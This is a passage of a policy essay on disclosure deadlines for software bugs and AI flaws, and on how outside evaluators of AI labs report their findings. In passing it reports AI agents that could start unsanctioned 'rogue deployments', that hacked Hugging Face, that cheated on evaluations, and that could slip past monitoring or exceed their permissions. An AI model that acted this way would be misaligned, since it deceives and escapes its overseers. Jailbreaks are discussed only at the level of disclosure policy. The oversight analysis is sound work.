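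Vendors told Project Zero that a sudden change would expose unfixed bugs to attackers. They also feared having to fix the bugs it reported ahead of worse ones that came without a deadline, and warned that some companies might stop trying. The team introduced the new deadlines in stages partly for these reasons. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who predicts that software maintainers will "burn out and give up". Silvanovich replied that volunteer projects had fixed every bug her team reported to them in 2026 in under 30 days, apart from one that took 31.

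That is encouraging, but ITPro's quotation from her doesn't include the number of bugs. Project Zero also reports only serious flaws and writes them up carefully. A volunteer who receives fifty reports of mixed quality in a week may do much worse.

### Anthropic's change of November 2026

Three days after Silvanovich's post, Anthropic shortened its own deadlines for bugs that it finds with its Claude models in software that other people maintain. These deadlines don't cover flaws that outsiders find in Claude.

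Anthropic used to publish the bugs it reported after 90 days. For bugs it reports on or after 1 January 2027, it aims to publish after 30 days if the bug is of high or critical severity and after 45 days otherwise, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner. If a maintainer doesn't answer, Anthropic will take the report to an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. Once a patch exists, it will generally hold back the full technical details for 30 days, down from 45, to give users time to install it. When attackers are already exploiting a bug, the target remains seven days.

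Suppose Anthropic reports a serious bug on 4 January 2027. The dates under each set of rules would be as follows.

| Event | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic turns to a coordinator if the maintainer hasn't answered | 3 February | 19 January |
| Anthropic publishes if there is no patch | 4 April | 3 February |
| Full technical detail, if the maintainer releases a patch on 25 January | 11 March | 24 February |
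| Anthropic publishes if attackers are already using the bug | 11 January | 11 January |

A less serious bug reported on the same day would be due on 18 February. In the example with the patch, Anthropic could announce the bug on 25 January and publish the full details a month later. Patching in time keeps the details private for three weeks beyond the original deadline, which gives maintainers a reason to hurry that they don't have under Project Zero's new rule.

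A maintainer who is making progress as the deadline approaches can ask for more time and may get 14 days, which would move a 3 February deadline to 17 February. If attackers are already using the bug, the extension is seven days. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, Anthropic will negotiate a separate timetable for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update, and for flaws that can be fixed only by changing an internet standard. If many projects share the same weakness, the company aims to warn them all before it publishes. It may also change the dates in exceptional circumstances, and would give its reasons. The new deadlines don't cover bugs that Claude has found but no human has reviewed.

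Anthropic may also shorten the month's delay for technical details if they are already public or would help defenders stop an attack, and may lengthen it if the patch is unusually hard to install or the bug affects unusually many systems.

Anthropic's reasons resemble Project Zero's. The company thinks that if one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too, and that models now help write patches. But by 2 November Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for only 629, about one in eight. Some of those reports were presumably recent, and maintainers may have patched other flaws without telling the company. Even so, many projects will probably miss a 30-day deadline.

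Anthropic has missed deadlines itself. VulnCheck, a security company, complained that ten findings had passed the 90-day limit without appearing on Anthropic's public dashboard of findings, and that 168 more would reach the limit within the next 30 days. In November Anthropic acknowledged that it was still holding overdue reports of serious bugs. It is giving the maintainers of the affected software 30 more days before it publishes. The extension may be considerate, since publishing so many unpatched bugs at once would leave many users exposed. But maintainers who have seen one deadline pass without consequence have less reason to believe the next, and Anthropic will be asking them to meet a much shorter one.

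Anthropic's bounties set the company no deadline, so a researcher who reports a jailbreak in Claude on 4 January can't expect anything to happen 30 days later, on 3 February. Yet Anthropic's reasons for the 30-day window seem to fit its own models quite well, since other people can probably rediscover many jailbreaks too.

Google has gone somewhat further with its own products. Under *Expanding Transparency*, the company will automatically publish reports submitted to its main bug bounty from 1 December 2026 if they earn $10,000 or more, with an exception for some special events and grants. Researchers won't need to ask permission. But Google will wait until at least 30 days after it has fixed a flaw, so flaws it never fixes won't be published automatically.

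### Can AI flaws have deadlines?

Some academics have already applied the software custom to AI. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in July 2023 that they could get ChatGPT to reproduce text from its training data, including personal information. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* on 28 November, 90 days later. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and another group of colleagues worked out one layer of two OpenAI models by querying them. Before publishing, they told the companies whose services were vulnerable, and OpenAI and Google changed their systems in response. These cases show that researchers can give AI companies notice and still publish, but both groups reported to large companies that responded.

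Two proposals would make such notice routine. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes standard report forms and rules of conduct for researchers, who would give the developer a chance to reduce the harm before they publish. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and would promise not to take legal action against researchers acting in good faith. Cattell and colleagues describe the software custom as giving the vendor "sufficient time", and several of their proposals would help people agree when that time should start. Developers would document what each model is for, an automated process would help reproduce reported flaws, and an independent panel would settle disputes. Without such measures, a developer could spend most of a 30-day window arguing that the model was behaving normally.

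The main objection is that no single deadline suits every AI repair. Anthropic trained a new filter for Fable 5 within three weeks of the government's order. Retraining a model or changing its architecture is a different kind of job, and the developer may not know at the start whether it will work. A developer that has to retrain will miss a 30-day deadline through no fault of its own, while a six-month deadline lets a developer that only has to update a filter leave the flaw open for most of that time. CERT/CC's staff have the same difficulty with software and answer "It depends" when asked how long is long enough.

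Deadlines could vary with the type of repair, as CERT/CC's and Anthropic's already do for flaws in technical standards. But the assessor usually can't tell which repair a model needs, and the developer has a reason to claim it needs the slowest one. The assessor could therefore assume that a filter or another partial measure will be enough, and set a short deadline. A developer that needs to retrain the model would then have to ask for an extension, explain how it is protecting people in the meantime, and commit to a date, much as vendors did to get Project Zero's 14-day grace period.

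Varying the deadline by severity is more contentious. Anthropic does it, but generally defers to the maintainer when they disagree about how severe a bug is, so a maintainer who plays down a serious bug may gain 15 days. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* reports that Project Zero refuses to do so because severity changes the harm a bug can do but not the chance that attackers will find it. That is true, but the harm matters too. It is less obvious whether severity should shorten or lengthen the deadline. CERT/CC's staff write in one document that especially serious threats will probably shorten their schedule, and in another they list severe impact among the reasons for holding back publication. Both make sense, because a jailbreak that yields weapons instructions needs an especially fast repair but is also especially dangerous to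 publish before it is repaired.

Other parts of the software rules fit AI unevenly. The delay between releasing a patch and publishing full technical details gives users time to install the patch, but users of a hosted model have nothing to install. The better reason to delay details about a hosted model is that the same method may work on other companies' models. If a developer releases a model for anyone to download, old copies stay in use, and there may be no delay long enough. The seven-day rule is also harder to apply to AI. An assessor of ordinary software may hear about attacks from the victims, but evidence that people are using a jailbreak is mostly in the developer's logs. The developer would shorten its own deadline by sharing that evidence.

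A more serious difficulty is that a deadline relies on the threat to publish an unfixed flaw. Project Zero has argued that publishing does little harm, because a typical report describes one part of an attack and the rest takes a lot of skilled work. Language models have probably weakened that argument even for software, and it never applied well to jailbreaks, which readers can often use straight away. A developer can guess that no responsible assessor will publish a method for extracting weapons advice, whether after 30 days or 90, so the deadline puts little pressure on the developer in the case where a quick fix matters most.

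The threat to publish is more believable when publication would help the people at risk. For the hospital's email agent, the assessor can promise to warn hospitals on day 30, and the developer should expect her to do it. For the weapons jailbreak, she could still promise to announce on day 30 that it exists and has not been fixed, without revealing the method.

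## A full report for the developer and a shorter one for the public

An assessor can also write two reports. The developer immediately gets the full one, with the method, the logs and the exact place where a safeguard failed. The public gets the conclusions and enough of the evidence to judge them, without the parts that would help an attacker or reveal a trade secret. If nobody can use the public report in an attack, the assessor doesn't have to wait for a repair before publishing it.

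Suppose an assessor working inside an AI developer discovers that the company's monitoring of its internal AI agents misses certain actions. The engineers need to know which actions and why, while regulators and customers need to know that the monitoring had a serious gap, how she looked for it and what the company has done since. She could send the engineers a full report on Monday and publish a shorter one on Friday.

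Government institutes favour something similar. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes reporting principles for every kind of evaluator, from developers to independent researchers. The UK AI Security Institute summarises the piece as a case for maximum transparency combined with "selective disclosure". Evaluators would state clearly what a test was for and how they ran it, but withhold sensitive material such as datasets on biological weapons and insights about jailbreaks. Withholding this material prevents misuse and keeps test questions out of the training data for later models, which might otherwise score well just because they had seen the answers.

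Dangerous detail is fairly easy to recognise, but confidential detail is harder because the same document may be both a trade secret and the best evidence of a risk. A company's training methods, for instance, are valuable to its rivals but may also show whether training rewarded a model for deceiving people. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets*, a person familiar with evaluators' past dealings with AI companies says this overlap has led to arguments and redactions. So it matters who edits the public report, who may redact it, and whether the evaluator can tell readers about the redactions. It also matters how much notice the company gets, who sees the full version, and whether anybody checks the fixes. Evaluators and companies settled these points in very different ways during 2026.

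### METR's Frontier Risk Report

For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR studied how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026. The companies shared their most capable internal models, the raw text in which those models reason before answering, and non-public information about how they monitored the agents. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved which of its non-public information could be disclosed. METR then wrote the public report, which came out on 19 May, 64 days after the assessment ended.

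As a courtesy, METR sent the companies a draft of the public report one week before its planned publication. It didn't ask for their approval, but it made minor edits for accuracy and added some information after reading their comments. A week is short for a report on four companies, but each had already seen its own private report.

The terms for redaction favoured the companies. Each could redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself, and METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgment. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, no company redacted anything important to the conclusions. But the companies did remove some interesting details that supported key claims, and METR didn't mark where. Readers therefore have to trust METR that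 the unmarked redactions weren't important to its conclusions, and they can't tell how many there were or who asked for them.

A company could also leave the pilot silently at any time before it had approved the use of its information. METR names four participants, but readers couldn't know whether a fifth had joined and then left. The company with the most to hide has the best reason to leave, so a silent exit could make the industry look safer than it is. The option to leave may also persuade a nervous company to join. METR says it offered this option partly to protect its working relationships with the companies. For the same reason, it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment.

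Even so, the main conclusion was uncomfortable for the four companies. METR judged that their internal agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but that it couldn't have survived serious efforts to stop it. METR stands by its conclusions but concedes that the pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability.

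### Evaluations that a company can edit or approve

In June, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and this time OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would look for confidential information and wouldn't judge METR's conclusions about safety. METR says that it didn't change its conclusions or tone because of the review, and that it was free to publish anything that depended only on information that is now public.

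METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same test setup, and OpenAI let it report this in the post. But their understanding was informal and not binding. METR noted in a footnote that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information, and it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A company with that right doesn't need to ask for a remediation window, because it can withhold its approval.

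METR later assessed Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text. METR could therefore have refused to approve edits it disagreed with. That is better protection than an informal understanding, but it doesn't necessarily mean METR could have published confidential evidence over Anthropic's objection.

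### The dispute over the Hugging Face report

The August investigation of how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face tested these arrangements on a real incident. METR and Redwood Research had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report. According to Reuters, the investigators also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They say they removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

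Some readers refused to call the report independent. OpenAI could redact it and decide whether to invite the same investigators back after the next incident, so it could influence what they wrote without threatening them. The investigators partly conceded this, writing that they had worried about deterring developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents, and that this worry shaped their choices about drafting, editing and redaction.

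Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, also criticised the quality of the analysis. The investigators had so much material to review that they delegated much of the work to AI agents, which they said have significantly worse judgment than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. OpenAI controlled how much time the investigators had, and more time might have helped with these problems.

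The investigators stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. They also disclosed most of the weaknesses that critics later cited. They seem to have kept control of their conclusions, but OpenAI controlled what evidence readers saw and, at first, what the investigators themselves saw.

### 61 pages for OpenAI and a summary for everyone else

METR and Redwood Research's second project at OpenAI that summer is the clearest example of a split report. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each nonprofit tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. They had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They were accompanied on site by OpenAI employees and worked on company devices that never left the building. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the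 researchers found several new weaknesses that could have let agents escape monitoring or exceed their permissions.

OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, 72 days after the exercise ended. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from the summary. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood Research could not independently disclose the redactions, so readers can't tell whether something important is missing.

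UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, citing CNBC, reports that the two nonprofits never meant the pilot to give the public full transparency about the monitoring system, according to their own explanation. They expect future evaluations to be more open. It's reasonable to keep the details of unfixed monitoring gaps private. But a statement such as "OpenAI removed two passages that bear on our conclusions" wouldn't help an intruder, so security doesn't explain why the evaluators couldn't say even that.

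OpenAI told METR and Redwood Research that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards. The evaluators had not verified the patches when they published, and only a retest could show whether the fixes worked. The assurance also covers only production safeguards, so a weakness elsewhere in the system might still be unpatched. OpenAI was expanding the monitoring during the exercise, but the evaluators assessed it as it stood on or before 21 July, so by October the public was reading about a version at least three months old.

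### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. On 16 November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. All four may publish their findings after OpenAI redacts confidential information, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The other terms of the agreements differ considerably.

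**Transluce** is a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms under which its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, reviewing the company's tests of trained models for problems such as deception and manipulation. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read transcripts from earlier training and testing. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. OpenAI pays for computing and equipment but doesn't pay Transluce or its staff. OpenAI also approves each embedded staff member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

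Transluce has editorial control of its report, with two restrictions. The first is that OpenAI receives the report before release and can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. If the redactions meaningfully affect the conclusions, Transluce may say so publicly. It can take a disagreement to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly, and the committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings.

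The second restriction goes further, because it bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce caught such a model deceiving its testers, the committee would learn about the problem but the public would not, even if OpenAI never fixed it and kept using the model for its own research. Transluce doesn't say when the restriction ends, and it's unclear whether the results could be published if OpenAI later released the model.

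OpenAI has reasons for the restriction, since test results could reveal to competitors what an unreleased model can do, and the model may change before release. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report* drew on four companies' most capable internal models and still gave the public a conclusion about the risk from internal agents. Such a general conclusion would reveal little to a competitor, but a ban on all results prevents its publication.

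**Apollo Research**, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. It will assess four claims about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to work covertly against its developer. The claims are that training didn't encourage subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on the rest, including the questions it couldn't assess.

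The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's summary of its disclosure terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This principle is good but hard to enforce, because most unfavourable evidence inside a company is also confidential, and OpenAI could often cite confidentiality as its reason. Apollo's protection is that it can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

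Apollo also can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that her team switched off a monitor for a weekend. Apollo can look for proof in the logs, if it has access to them, or ask OpenAI to confirm what she said. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it can't report what the engineer said.

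There is a case for such a rule, since employees repeat rumours and an evaluator who hears half of a conversation can easily misunderstand it. But engineers' accounts are often the first evidence of bad company practice, such as a skipped test, and publishing that kind of finding does little to help attackers. The attestation rule therefore gives OpenAI control over the findings it has the weakest claim to keep secret. Unless OpenAI must answer within a set time, it can also delay a finding by deciding slowly.

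UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI also selects which employees Apollo meets, although Apollo can suggest candidates. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, risk security or expose intellectual property.

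This falls short of Apollo's own principles. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that Apollo thinks a truly independent evaluation requires the same access an employee has, including access to useful records that a developer might prefer to hide. Apollo also considers the right to explain its working conditions and their limits in public an essential term, and OpenAI granted that right but did not give Apollo the same access as an employee.

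METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR can choose what to investigate within that run. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, was still under discussion when the company announced the agreements, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October.

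**Goodfire** specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It will monitor and debug training runs, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's own researchers are its "primary audience". Goodfire will also publish what it learns as the work progresses. Of the four arrangements, this may get problems fixed fastest, because the findings go straight to the people who train the models. It is less useful for holding OpenAI to account, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work.

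The publication terms of the assessments compare as follows.

| Assessment | Who controls the public text | What the company can keep out | What evaluators can tell readers about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier Risk Report*, May | METR | Any non-public information about itself | METR noted those it judged highly relevant |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | METR wrote it, but OpenAI had to approve it | Anything that rested on non-public information | METR disclosed the approval right and said the review changed no conclusions |
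| Hugging Face, August | METR and Redwood Research, who made edits after OpenAI's feedback | Non-public information | They published a statement on redactions |
| Monitoring pilot, October | METR and Redwood Research, but only for a broad summary | Sensitive information, and the 61-page report | They could not disclose redactions independently |
| Transluce, from December | Transluce | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | It can say if restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |
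| Apollo Research, four months | Apollo | Confidential evidence, and employees' statements that nobody has confirmed | It can explain how they affect its conclusions |

### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic has chosen a very different sort of first evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, and Anthropic will fund it directly. The two companies have had a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. Tom's Guide reported in October that the standards for access, reporting and funding were still unsettled. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

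Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". A few weeks later, Anthropic told Reuters that it was taking this position in talks with evaluators it had worked with before, who would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while they established a working relationship. Faculty is Anthropic's first embedded evaluator. If Anthropic counts it as a new firm, Faculty may need permission to publish, which METR didn't need for the *Frontier Risk Report*.

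Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control, partly because they feared that evaluators' staff would take secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this description didn't fit all of its discussions, and by 8 October its talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over whole reports and said that evaluators can disclose whether it has made major redactions. METR and Redwood Research had no independent right to disclose major redactions when they published their monitoring summary later that month, but they had carried out the pilot in the summer, perhaps under older terms.

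### A time limit without a number

Evaluators had asked for more than this. On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, and within weeks more than 200 researchers had signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, access like that of highly privileged employees, and protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding. It also calls for them to have no other significant business with the company they assess, a condition Accenture doesn't appear to meet.

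The signatories would allow only a "time-limited redaction process" to protect the company's critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, personal privacy, security and public safety. That is much narrower than Transluce's agreement, which lets OpenAI ask to redact any non-public information, a category that covers nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, had signed the letter in a personal capacity eight weeks before Transluce announced its terms, which suggests that even a well-known evaluator has little bargaining power.

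Neither the letter nor Transluce's announcement gives a number of days for redaction. METR did give companies a week's notice for the *Frontier Risk Report*, but as a courtesy so they could read the finished draft. The companies had settled what METR could disclose before it began. Without a fixed number of days, a company still considering its redactions in the third month can claim that the process is time-limited and the time isn't up.

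The signatories cite AEF-1, the forum's standard set of terms for evaluations, as an example of how to make such conditions more uniform, and list the *Frontier Risk Report* among its early uses. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions it worked under, which should make its report easier to compare with others. However, a restriction can still limit an evaluator even when it is faithfully documented.

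### What critics and evaluators think of the bargain

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where they might find problems that nobody thought to mention. She thinks employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Limited access therefore restricts what evaluators can publish, even when they have editorial control.

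Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators and one of three safety employees the company later fired, makes a similar point. He argues that embedded auditing works only if auditors get employee-level access and are not "hired to do a specific job", and he accuses OpenAI of quietly abandoning Altman's promise. He may have a grievance, but Transluce also says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

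Other critics worry about dependence. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the company Humane Intelligence and signed the open letter, told Reuters that the companies' control over access gives them leverage over what evaluators report. Infobae adds that outsiders may be unable to check how Apollo reached its conclusions if OpenAI limits the supporting evidence. These objections are more serious together, because readers who can't check the evidence have to trust the judgment of an evaluator that has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

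OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees and use a process to get company statements about things they learned informally. Apollo calls its pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights. METR has similarly defended restricted evaluations as prototypes that let both sides work out the mechanics before anyone relies on such evaluations for formal oversight.

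That defence is persuasive for a first pilot, and some terms have improved. OpenAI could veto METR's text in June, while Transluce's November agreement included editorial control, an appeal route and an unredacted copy for a board committee. But Transluce can't publish conclusions about internal models, which METR could do in May.

### When a redaction right works as a remediation window

As the parties have described them, none of these agreements contains a strict remediation window, meaning a stated period for repairs after which the evaluator may publish. The *Frontier Risk Report* was subject to a factual review and a redaction right. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had an approval right that could have delayed publication indefinitely. The Hugging Face agreement excluded the company's planned repairs from the investigation. Transluce and Apollo have accepted redaction rights, and Accenture's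 reporting terms were still undecided in October.

The monitoring pilot comes closest to coordinated disclosure. OpenAI had the full findings 72 days before the public could read the summary, and said it had patched the weaknesses in its production safeguards by then. But no announced deadline required OpenAI to finish by October, and the delay may have had more to do with writing and redaction than with repairs.

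A redaction right can have the same effect without anyone intending it. Suppose Transluce sends OpenAI its report in late January and OpenAI objects to four paragraphs about a weak test. The two sides argue for a month, then take the dispute to the committee. Meanwhile, OpenAI's engineers rewrite the test. When the report appears in April, OpenAI can add that it has already dealt with the problem. It has had a remediation window of more than two months without having to request it, justify it or commit to a date.

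Evaluators could make this harder by asking for the reason behind each redaction. A trade secret may need to stay out of the report permanently. A detail the company removes because a flaw is still open should be restored once the flaw is fixed, or on an agreed date unless publishing it would still be dangerous. The rest of the report could come out in the meantime, with a note that one finding is awaiting a fix and when the evaluator will report on it again.

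## Letting an outside body set the publication date

If neither the developer nor the researcher who found the flaw is well placed to set the publication date, an outside body could set it. That body would see many reports, so it could treat them alike, and it would keep following up with the developer after the researcher had moved on to other work.

### How a clearinghouse would handle a report

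Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to set the publication date for jailbreak findings. If a researcher found a jailbreak that got weapons instructions out of three companies' chatbots, for example, the clearinghouse would decide when the finding could be published.

1. She submits it. The clearinghouse accepts reports about released models all year round, from users as well as researchers. It checks who she is and has her sign a confidentiality agreement that lets her describe her work in general terms later.
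2. The clearinghouse grades it on a standard severity scale, written with input from all the leading developers. Outside specialists, in this case probably chemists or biologists, check whether the answers are as dangerous as they look.
3. It notifies all three companies and the relevant government bodies at the same time.
4. A limited embargo begins, long enough to give the companies a reasonable time to fix the flaw. Meanwhile the clearinghouse helps them share repairs, for example by hosting a secure dataset on which each company can train its filters.
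5. When the embargo ends, the clearinghouse helps her publish under her own name and pays her from a fund to which the developers contribute. It also publishes figures on how often people find jailbreaks, how severe they are and how long each model took to fix.

The third step would spare the researcher from working out whether a bounty agreement lets her warn the second and third companies.

The figures in the last step may matter more than the embargo, because a clearinghouse could publish them without revealing the method. If one company usually takes nine days and another takes five months, customers and regulators can draw their own conclusions without attackers learning anything useful.

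Such figures could be misleading. A popular model attracts more attackers, so its developer could have the most reported jailbreaks and still have the best safeguards. Time-to-fix also depends on what counts as a fix. A company that adds a narrow filter in two days would look better than one that spends two months blocking the whole class of attack, unless the clearinghouse retests both fixes.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't say how many days the embargo should last or who could extend it. Developers already say they need "reasonable time." Barton-Cooper and Gleave do suggest that a clearinghouse would give regulators an institutional basis for mandatory repair deadlines. Choosing a number would be easier after a year of collecting repair times, but the first year's deadline would have to be set without that data.

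The three companies will also finish their repairs at different times. If the embargo lasts until the slowest company has repaired its model, that company in effect controls the date for everyone. If it ends on a fixed day, the slowest company's model may still be vulnerable when the method is published. The clearinghouse could avoid this by announcing on the fixed day that the jailbreak exists and which companies have fixed it, while keeping the method private.

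The developers would also have some influence over a body that is supposed to overrule them, because they would help write the severity scale and pay for the bounties. A compulsory fee that didn't depend on how the clearinghouse graded flaws would reduce that influence, but only a government could impose one. The clearinghouse would be an obvious target for thieves too, because it would hold working jailbreaks for every leading model. Longpre and colleagues raise the same concern about any system that gathers unrepaired flaws in one place.

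*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a related scheme in which developers would report their own safety information to government, to one another and to independent experts. Only developers that contribute would receive reports from the others. This restriction gives companies a reason to join and makes sense for research on safeguards or lessons from near misses, but it makes less sense for a jailbreak that works on every company's model. If the clearinghouse withholds a warning from a non-contributing company, the harm will fall mostly on the attacker's victims rather than on the company.

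Because a clearinghouse would take time to set up, Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let companies keep grading reports themselves for now. They want each company to publish its severity scale and ideally to let a researcher appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only if its leadership signed off, and the published statistics would show how often that happened. This is much weaker than giving an outside body control over the date, but it would make it harder for a junior employee to close a serious report by calling it minor.

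### FLARE-AI and CERT/CC

Part of the infrastructure already exists. FLARE-AI, an open-source tool built by Longpre and colleagues, sends one report to many recipients. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it came out in July 2026. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the tool directs the reporter to the proper authorities and stops, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime.

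Otherwise the tool produces a standard file that both people and software can read. The reporter can just download the file, or she can choose recipients from dozens of developers, security agencies, coordinators and public databases. If she names a model, the tool adds the relevant developer and coordinators to the distribution list.

Longpre and colleagues designed it after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know which reporting channels existed, particularly at OpenAI and Anthropic. Of the 12 reporting systems they compared, eight coordinate with other organisations after receiving a report and only three let the reporter stay anonymous.

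FLARE-AI delivers reports but doesn't grade them, negotiate with developers or set a publication date. By default it stores nothing, which protects reporters and leaves no data to steal, but also means it can't remind a developer that a month has passed. Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

Someone at the receiving end therefore has to manage the embargo, and CERT/CC is the most experienced candidate. Its 45-day default would give each report a publication date that the developer can't simply refuse. Two members of the CERT division at CERT/CC's parent organisation co-wrote FLARE-AI.

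CERT/CC has already coordinated some AI cases. In April 2025 it published a note on two jailbreaks that worked on several companies' chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Company-run bounties handle this kind of shared flaw worst. Because there was a single note, nobody had to write a separate advisory for each company, and readers could see that the weakness was not one developer's mistake.

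An earlier case, LeftoverLocals, shows that even a well-known coordinator can't force a company to respond. The flaw, in graphics chips, could let one program on a shared machine read a language model's answers to another user. Trail of Bits, the security company that found it, started working with CERT/CC and the main chip makers in September 2023 and published about four months later, in January 2024. Trail of Bits says that it tried several times to reach Apple through CERT/CC and that Apple first responded three days before publication, but the late response didn't stop Trail of Bits from publishing.

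LeftoverLocals was a fairly conventional bug, and the affected chips and their patches could be identified. Disclosure is harder to coordinate for a jailbreak that keeps working in slightly altered forms, because the coordinator has to decide when the companies have done enough. CERT/CC's engineers can judge a patch, but they would need outside help to judge whether a chatbot's remaining answers about a pathogen are dangerous, so the specialists in Barton-Cooper and Gleave's second step are important.

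The US government is also setting up a clearinghouse, but for software flaws discovered by AI. According to disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026), President Trump's executive order of 2 June directs several agencies to create it to check the flaws and coordinate the patches. Flaws in the AI models themselves would need another arrangement, or an extension of this one.

### The audit regulator's twelve months

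American law already gives audit firms a remediation window run by an outside body. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. The board publishes the faults it finds in particular audits, without naming the companies audited. It initially keeps private its criticisms of a firm's quality controls, such as how the firm supervises or trains its staff.

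Under section 104(g)(2) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls stay private if the firm addresses them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months of the inspection report. If it doesn't, the board can publish them. The board decides whether the firm has done enough, though the firm can ask the Securities and Exchange Commission to review that decision.

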